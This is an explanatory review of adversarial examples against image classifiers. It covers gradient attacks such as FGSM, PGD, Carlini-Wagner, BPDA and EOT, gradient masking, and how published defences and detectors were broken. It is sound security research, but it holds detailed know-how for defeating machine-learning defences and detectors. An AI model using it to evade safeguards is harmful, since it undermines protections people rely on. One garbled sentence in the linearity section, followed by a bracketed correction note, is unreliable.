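# What adversarial attack and defence cycles reveal about neural network vulnerabilities

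## Adversarial examples and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it even though its true class has not changed. The best-known examples are photographs. A network that recognises a school bus may label it an ostrich after an attacker changes the picture's colour values by amounts too small for a person to see. Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks since 2013 and have published hundreds of defences against it. Most of the defences that other researchers examined closely have failed.

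An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture, scores each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker leaves the weights alone and instead computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest.

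### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to find the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They measured the size of a change by its length and kept every pixel within its legal range. The search worked reliably, and one well-known figure shows a set of unrelated photographs that the network labels "ostrich" after such changes. Random noise was much less effective. The network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hard to read, but it classified none correctly after far fainter deliberate changes.

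More surprisingly, adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. This happened even when the second network had a different architecture or was trained on a separate part of the data. Transfer is evidence against the simplest explanation, that each network has a few accidental flaws of its own. Researchers still disagree about what the networks have in common.

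In the same year, a computer security group approached the problem differently. Spammers had been evading learned filters for about a decade, and in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues set out to measure systematically how easily an attacker could evade a given detector. Their attacker starts with a malicious file and changes it step by step, using the gradient of the detector's score to lower that score. If a step takes the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attacker projects it back within that limit. They tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but not safely remove it. According to a later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, and the attack also worked on non-linear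 detectors, which earlier research had reported as safe.

### Limits on the attacker

Without a limit the problem is empty, since an attacker who replaces the bus with a picture of an ostrich has fooled nobody. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore build the limit into the definition. Take an image x with true class y, a classifier f and a measure of distance D. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

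D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to a picture. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that no change within this budget alters what the picture shows, so researchers keep budgets small. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton created CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in many more classes, some as similar as two breeds of dog, and is much harder to classify. Early papers also used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, which is much easier.

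Distance usually means one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 limits the combined change across the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could use it all to move one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

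Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited but defend it as a starting point. They argue that it is exact enough to make robustness claims testable, and that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

### Why small changes add up

One early guess was that deep networks are so extremely non-linear that pockets of error lie close to every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from the simplest possible classifier, a linear score

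s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

which might mean "cat" above zero and "dog" below. An attacker who wants to lower the score moves each input by ε against the sign of its weight. Every term then falls by ε times the size of its weight and nothing cancels, so the score drops by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight.

For a CIFAR-10 image with weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the drop is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, which is enough to change the label of an image that scored 0.9 for "cat" to "dog". If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift for weights of similar size is ε·m·√n, or about 0.017. The deliberate change is √3,072, or roughly 55, times as effective as noise of equal size, although no individual change matters much. This advantage grows with the size of the image,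 reaching about 390 times at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a network acts much like the score above over distances as short as the budget. A single-step attack based on this assumption raised one network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4%, with a generous budget of 0.25. Training the network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. This is to be expected if random pushes mostly cancel out.

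This seems to me-free of mystery only up to a point.

[Correction: delete the line above, which is garbled. The section continues here.]

The linear explanation is only an approximation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen if the loss were linear. The explanation also accounts better for how a small change can have a large effect than for why training produces weights that allow this.

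### Two standard attacks

The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the colour values. The attacker uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves each colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear model, this is the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst change, because the gradient can change as the colour values change.

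Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure for the ℓ∞ norm roughly as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
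3. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat, sometimes a thousand times or more.

With a budget of 8, a colour value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If an update moves it from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could still exist.

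### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and any defence around it. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or works from a substitute model. In a transfer attack, which is the second kind of black-box attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the target.

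*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that needs only the labels a model returns. The researchers trained digit classifiers on services run by Amazon and Google, then attacked them without using any knowledge of their internals. They sent each classifier 800 queries, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, and ran FGSM on the substitute. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images and the Google model 88.94%. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST, almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so these percentages do not carry over to colour photographs.

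Evaluators nonetheless prefer white-box tests. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper limit

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ideally, evaluators would measure the share for which no change within the budget causes an error, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves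 that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have been too weak, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. A certificate, a proof that no change within a stated size alters the answer on a given input, provides a lower limit.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack from four attacks that need no tuning by hand. They retested more than 50 published models, and nearly all proved less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. The gap was much smaller for the top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 ranking, which used AutoAttack as its standard attack. That model had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack. Its developers had measured a robust accuracy of 66.56% with a slightly different mix of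 attacks, a difference of two images in 10,000.

Clean accuracy matters too, because making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds that even the most recent robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy, although the gap is smaller than it was for early robust models.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

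An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Standard attacks come with settings that suited earlier models, so their failure against a new defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues ask the inventors of a defence to try as hard as they can to break it themselves. The attack must stay within the defence's own claim. An attack that changes the input by more than the stated budget may be informative, but it does not break the defence. Tramèr and colleagues describe a common shortcut of reusing an attack that broke another defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

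The usual problem in testing a defence is gradient masking, in which the defence's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that still exist. Comparing a ramp-shaped score with a staircase-shaped one shows how this happens. For the ramp, suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, the model's score is x itself, and the answer changes from "cat" to "dog" when the score reaches 0.5. The original input is 0.43, and the attack's budget lets it change x by up to 0.1. Because the score rises steadily with x, PGD can follow the gradient from 0.43 to 0.5 and find an adversarial example.

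Now the defender rounds the score down to the nearest tenth, which turns the ramp into a staircase. The slope is zero on each flat section, so PGD stays where it started, however many steps it takes. (In one dimension, a random start could land beyond 0.5 by luck, but this is much less likely in 3,072 dimensions.) The evaluator records the model as robust, even though its answer still changes at 0.5, as it did before the rounding.

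An attacker can get round this by trying points without using gradients, since an input of 0.51 gives "dog". The attacker can also attack the smooth ramp and use the result against the staircase. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) has a similar picture, with a flat defended model beside a substitute whose slope is still usable. It concludes that transfer attacks can evade any defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find without correcting the model's wrong answers.

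Masking takes several forms and can be unintentional. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant does not change its answers, but it can push the network's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason, and PGD was ineffective against it. When they divided the scores by a constant, which also leaves the answers unchanged, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

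*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs that a defence's evaluation may be unreliable. A single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, so if it fails on some images, the attack is flawed.

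A fall in robust accuracy can therefore expose either a weakness in the network or a flaw in the earlier test. Dividing that CIFAR-10 model's scores corrected a measurement but revealed nothing new about how the network tells a cat from a dog. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks with different training data does reveal something about the networks, or about the data they learned from, and no correction to the test will remove it. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them, so a broken defence does not by itself reveal a new weakness in neural networks.

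## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2015–2017

In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, based mainly at Pennsylvania State University, published *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of a known attack from 96% to under 1%. It needed only one extra round of training and no change to the network's design, but other researchers broke it eight months later.

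### Training on softened outputs

A classifier's raw score for a class is called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature, T, to this function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is its probability. Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a high temperature flattens the probabilities. The group's CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40, barely above the 0.1 of an even split among ten classes.

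Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress networks, by training a small one to copy the probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run it over the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as the labels.
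4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The new labels carry extra information. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", showing that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to keep the second network from becoming overconfident and to smooth its outputs around each image. They also showed algebraically that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient. They suspected that the weights would keep this smoothness after the temperature returned to 1, but wrote that this needed more analysis.

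They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to find the most influential pixels and sets them to an extreme value, a few at a time. The attacker could change at most 112 pixels, a seventh of an MNIST image. The attack aimed at all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images, making 900 attempts per network.

| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
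|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation never lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model, and wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. In hindsight, gradients that small look like a warning, because the group used 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot store numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision.

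### Why the gradient vanished

The algebra assumed fixed logits, but training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that, on MNIST, the absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Resetting the temperature to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large.

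Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 500. During training the softmax receives a lead of 5, which leaves the rival a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. At test time it receives the full 500, and the rival's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for the rival and exactly 1 for the correct class.

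The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the network's probability for that class minus the target value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Here every difference is zero. Backpropagation multiplies these differences by further terms to get the gradient for the pixels, so that gradient is also zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein later found the same kind of gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 model.

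The fix is to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner made this change to JSMA and simplified its rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST, the modified attack made the distilled network output the target class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed slightly more pixels. They conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

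### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A month later the same two researchers published a more general attack. PGD fixes a budget and raises the loss as far as it can. The method that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed looks instead for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen class t. In its ℓ2 version the attacker minimises

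‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared length of the change, f measures how far the network is from answering t, and c sets the balance between them. The two researchers compared seven candidates for f and based their attack on the best:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. If the target class has a logit of 2 and its strongest rival has 9, then f is 7, and any change that narrows the gap lowers it. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling and the search can concentrate on making the change smaller. With κ = 0 the picture only just crosses into the target class, while a larger κ gives a more confident mistake.

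Using logits makes a large difference even on a network with no defence. In one comparison on MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, the attack found an adversarial example for every image when f used logits and for only 44% when the same formula used probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found the reason by moving in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost steadily, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep later on. For one loss based on probabilities, the average slope was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, about half a million times steeper. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the end, where the size of the change has little effect on the search. The problem is most extreme in a distilled network, where the slope at the start is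 zero.

The attack also has to produce a legal picture. Cutting off illegal values after each step confuses optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and building the cut-off into the objective creates flat spots where the search can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables. They wrote each colour value of the new picture as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

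and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every choice of w gives a value between 0 and 1. A binary search picks c, and a last step rounds the result to whole colour values.

Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. All three reached the target class on 100% of images, with and without distillation. Because the attack has no upper limit on the size of the change, the distances are more informative than the success rate. With random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. But the average ℓ∞ change there was still only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

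Their temperature experiment is more decisive. As T rose from 1 to 100, JSMA failed more often, just as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average distance to the adversarial examples that the new attack found on MNIST barely correlated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature made adversarial examples harder for JSMA to find, but did not move them further from the original images.

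Carlini and Wagner also defeated defensive distillation with a transfer attack, which didn't use the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. At κ = 40, practically all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resists FGSM, the single-step attack. Vanishing gradients would account for that, but FGSM still did badly after the attacker divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

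In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), who had invented the original method, acknowledged that both transfer attacks and the new optimisation attacks evade it, and attributed the second weakness to gradient masking. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass, and the spread of its outputs measures its uncertainty. The second network then learns to put uncertain inputs in an extra "outlier" class. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 97.28%, against 98.41% without the defence. Transfer attacks did about as well as white-box ones, which is good evidence that little gradient masking remained, but an attack of the Carlini and Wagner type still succeeded at some settings of κ. Papernot and McDaniel tested only on MNIST and called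 the evaluation preliminary.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

The outlier class belonged to a wider change of strategy. Several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to recognise and reject them, on the assumption that an attack leaves some statistical trace. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten such defences from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

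- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has to train a copy on other data.
- A full-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's weights.

When the detector is a neural network, the full-knowledge attack combines it with the classifier into a single network that has the classifier's N classes plus one more, "adversarial". The added class has the logit (D + 1) × m, where m is the classifier's largest logit and D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags an input. The added class therefore has the largest logit exactly when the detector flags the input. The attacker runs the usual attack on the combined network, targeting one of the original N classes. If it succeeds, the classifier mislabels the input and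 the detector does not flag it.

Distances in the table below are ℓ2 averages, and the average for an undefended MNIST network is 2.05. A dash means that Carlini and Wagner gave no separate result, often because an easier attack had already succeeded.

| What the defence relied on | Zero knowledge | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% detected. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false alarms | 98% evade it, at 4% more distance | All evade it; MNIST distance 2.26 |
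| A separate network trained to spot attacks | MNIST: 98% detected. CIFAR-10: as above | As above | All evade it; MNIST distance 2.31 |
| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 84% evade it, or 98% at 28% more distance | Evaded; CIFAR-10 distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Unusual weight on an image's last principal components | Works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | – | Evaded by leaving those components alone |
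| Hiding all but the first principal components from the classifier | – | – | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network (MNIST) |
| Principal components of the inner layers | MNIST: 62% detected, with 37% false alarms. CIFAR-10: 56%, with 40% | – | – |
| A statistical test comparing two sets of images | No difference found, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | – | – |
| Closeness to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded at the same distance as with full knowledge (MNIST) | Evaded; MNIST distance 3.81 |
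| Disagreement between randomised runs (dropout) | MNIST: 75% detected. CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: 90% evade it, or 98% at distance 4.23 | 98% evade it; MNIST distance 3.68, CIFAR-10 distance up about fivefold |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | MNIST: corrects 80% of low-confidence attacks | – | Evaded with no extra distance |

Several of these defences had looked good only because their inventors tested them against weak attacks. The detector that read the inner layers caught 99% of examples made with FGSM or JSMA. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it, and it rejected more than a quarter of ordinary images. Blurring failed because a 3 by 3 average is equivalent to one more convolutional layer, so the attacker can treat it as part of the network and attack the whole.

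The principal-component detector is the most instructive failure because it relied on a property of MNIST. Principal component analysis represents each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial digits contained more of the last patterns than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the black border around MNIST digits, where the pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 patterns consist largely of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. An attack that doesn't avoid changing the border leaves faint grey there. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them.

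The detector based on closeness to training images had similar results. On MNIST, evading it required changes that people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it could not work at all, because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the photographs they came from.

The dropout detector held up best. It randomised the network and checked whether the label stayed the same, as was expected for natural images but not for adversarial ones. The first full-knowledge attack largely failed, with 60% of examples still detected. As with distillation, the problem was the use of probabilities instead of logits, this time in the uncertainty score, which meant no single value of c suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network, added up their logit losses and attacked them all together, which evaded the detector 98% of the time. The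 detector still gave some protection, because an example that fools many random versions at once is about as hard to make as one that transfers between networks. On CIFAR-10, such examples were roughly five times the usual distance from the original images. The changes were still invisible, but Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. This conclusion covers only the properties researchers had tried by 2017, and a better one could exist. Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers proposing defences to test them against strong attacks, to use more datasets than MNIST, and to report how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary images. Published defences continued to fail, and by 2024 Carlini had broken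 over 30 of them (Carlini, 2024, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*).

### Detection is about as hard as classification

Researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying adversarial examples correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the option to reject inputs at most doubles the size of the change a model can withstand. He defines a detector as robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. He showed that any such detector can be converted into a classifier that cannot reject inputs and is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of images.

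The proof is short. If a detector is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a cat, it accepts the original photograph as a cat and accepts no picture within 8/255 of it under a wrong label. Suppose an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4/255. The new classifier runs the detector on the changed picture and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within 4/255 of the changed picture for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the original photograph is within range. Any picture it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so its label must be "cat". Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

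Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that lies within ε/2 of another image the classifier labels differently. For an attacker who moves an image by ε to evade this detector, the classifier would have to give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the result. But one of those images is the halfway point, which is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly.

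Neither construction is practical, because searching a region of 3,072 dimensions for an accepted picture can take impossibly long. The theorem is still useful because the new classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. If data is the main limit, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be as surprising as a classifier with 90% at 4/255, where the best figure without extra data was about 79%.

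He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known model reached 30%. Another detector was reported to be robust on MNIST to ℓ2 changes of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. The 12 include detectors from three of the papers whose methods Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2017. The check shows only that the claims made for the other two detectors were not extraordinary.

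The theorem does not prove any of these claims false. Someone might achieve robustness through very long computation at test time, and then a good detector would no longer imply anything surprising. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto part of a picture. Still, the factor of two matches the results for certified defences, where a weak attack cannot inflate the numbers. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% at 4/255, and another group's independently built certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

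## Gradient masking in conference defences, 2018–2020

By early 2018, it was standard practice to test new defences against iterative attacks such as PGD, and several seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues re-examined the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, excluding two that came with certificates and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the remaining nine relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results directly from a defence's design. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the same conditions in which the inventors had claimed robustness.

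They found three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that jumps instead of changing smoothly.
- A stochastic gradient differs from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image.
- A vanishing or exploding gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control, because the defence performs a very long chain of calculations.

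Budgets in the table below are ℓ∞ unless marked otherwise. A dash means that Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable claim.

| Defence | Obfuscated gradient | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
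| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a way of detecting attacks | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 budget | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
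| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences that held up both train the model on adversarial examples.

### Thermometer encoding and BPDA

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" accepts the argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and tries to break the linearity at the input. It replaces each colour value with a row of digits, one per threshold, where a digit is 1 if the value is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising a value from 0.69 to 0.71 flips the seventh digit, which may change the network's scores. But that digit is constant on either side of 0.7, so its gradient there is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow.

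The inventors knew this and designed their own attack on the digits. Their model kept 50% robust accuracy against it, and 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training. One warning sign was that a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on a different model, cut the 80% to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues got round the jumps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass turns the image into scores and a loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying slopes along the way. BPDA treats the troublesome component differently on each pass:

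1. Find a smooth function g that behaves roughly like the component.
2. Run the image forward through the real defence, jumps included.
3. Work backwards as usual, but use the slope of g at that component.
4. Change the image in the direction this gives, and repeat.

For the thermometer-encoding digit with threshold k/l, where l is the number of levels, Athalye and colleagues chose the smooth substitute g(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), a ramp that begins to rise where the digit jumps. Many defences need no specially designed substitute. JPEG compression, for example, returns a picture close to the one it received, so on the backward pass the attacker can treat it as leaving the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on the forward pass as well, in place of the real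 component, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

BPDA reduced the encoded model's robust accuracy from 50% to 0%, and to 1% at half the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reaches without encoding. Its training had used a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a strong one like BPDA.

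### Random resizing and EOT

Another of the nine defences randomly resizes a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and a perturbation that works for one may fail for another. In their strongest attack, the inventors searched for a perturbation that worked on a small, fixed set of combinations, which reduced robust accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible.

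Expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from 2017, avoids the problem by sampling. At each step the attacker:

1. draws k new random transformations, t₁ to tₖ;
2. applies each to the current image and computes the gradient through both the transformation and the classifier;
3. averages the gradients and moves the image in that direction.

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

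∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

where E stands for the average over all the transformations the defence might choose. Changes that help with only a few sizes and positions tend to cancel out, and those that help with most of them remain. The inventors' attack had overfitted to its fixed set, which cannot happen when the sample changes at every step. EOT reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

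Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also fell to 0% accuracy when EOT used ten samples per step. Its inventors had tested it only against a single-step attack. EOT has since proved less dependable against defences built on diffusion models.

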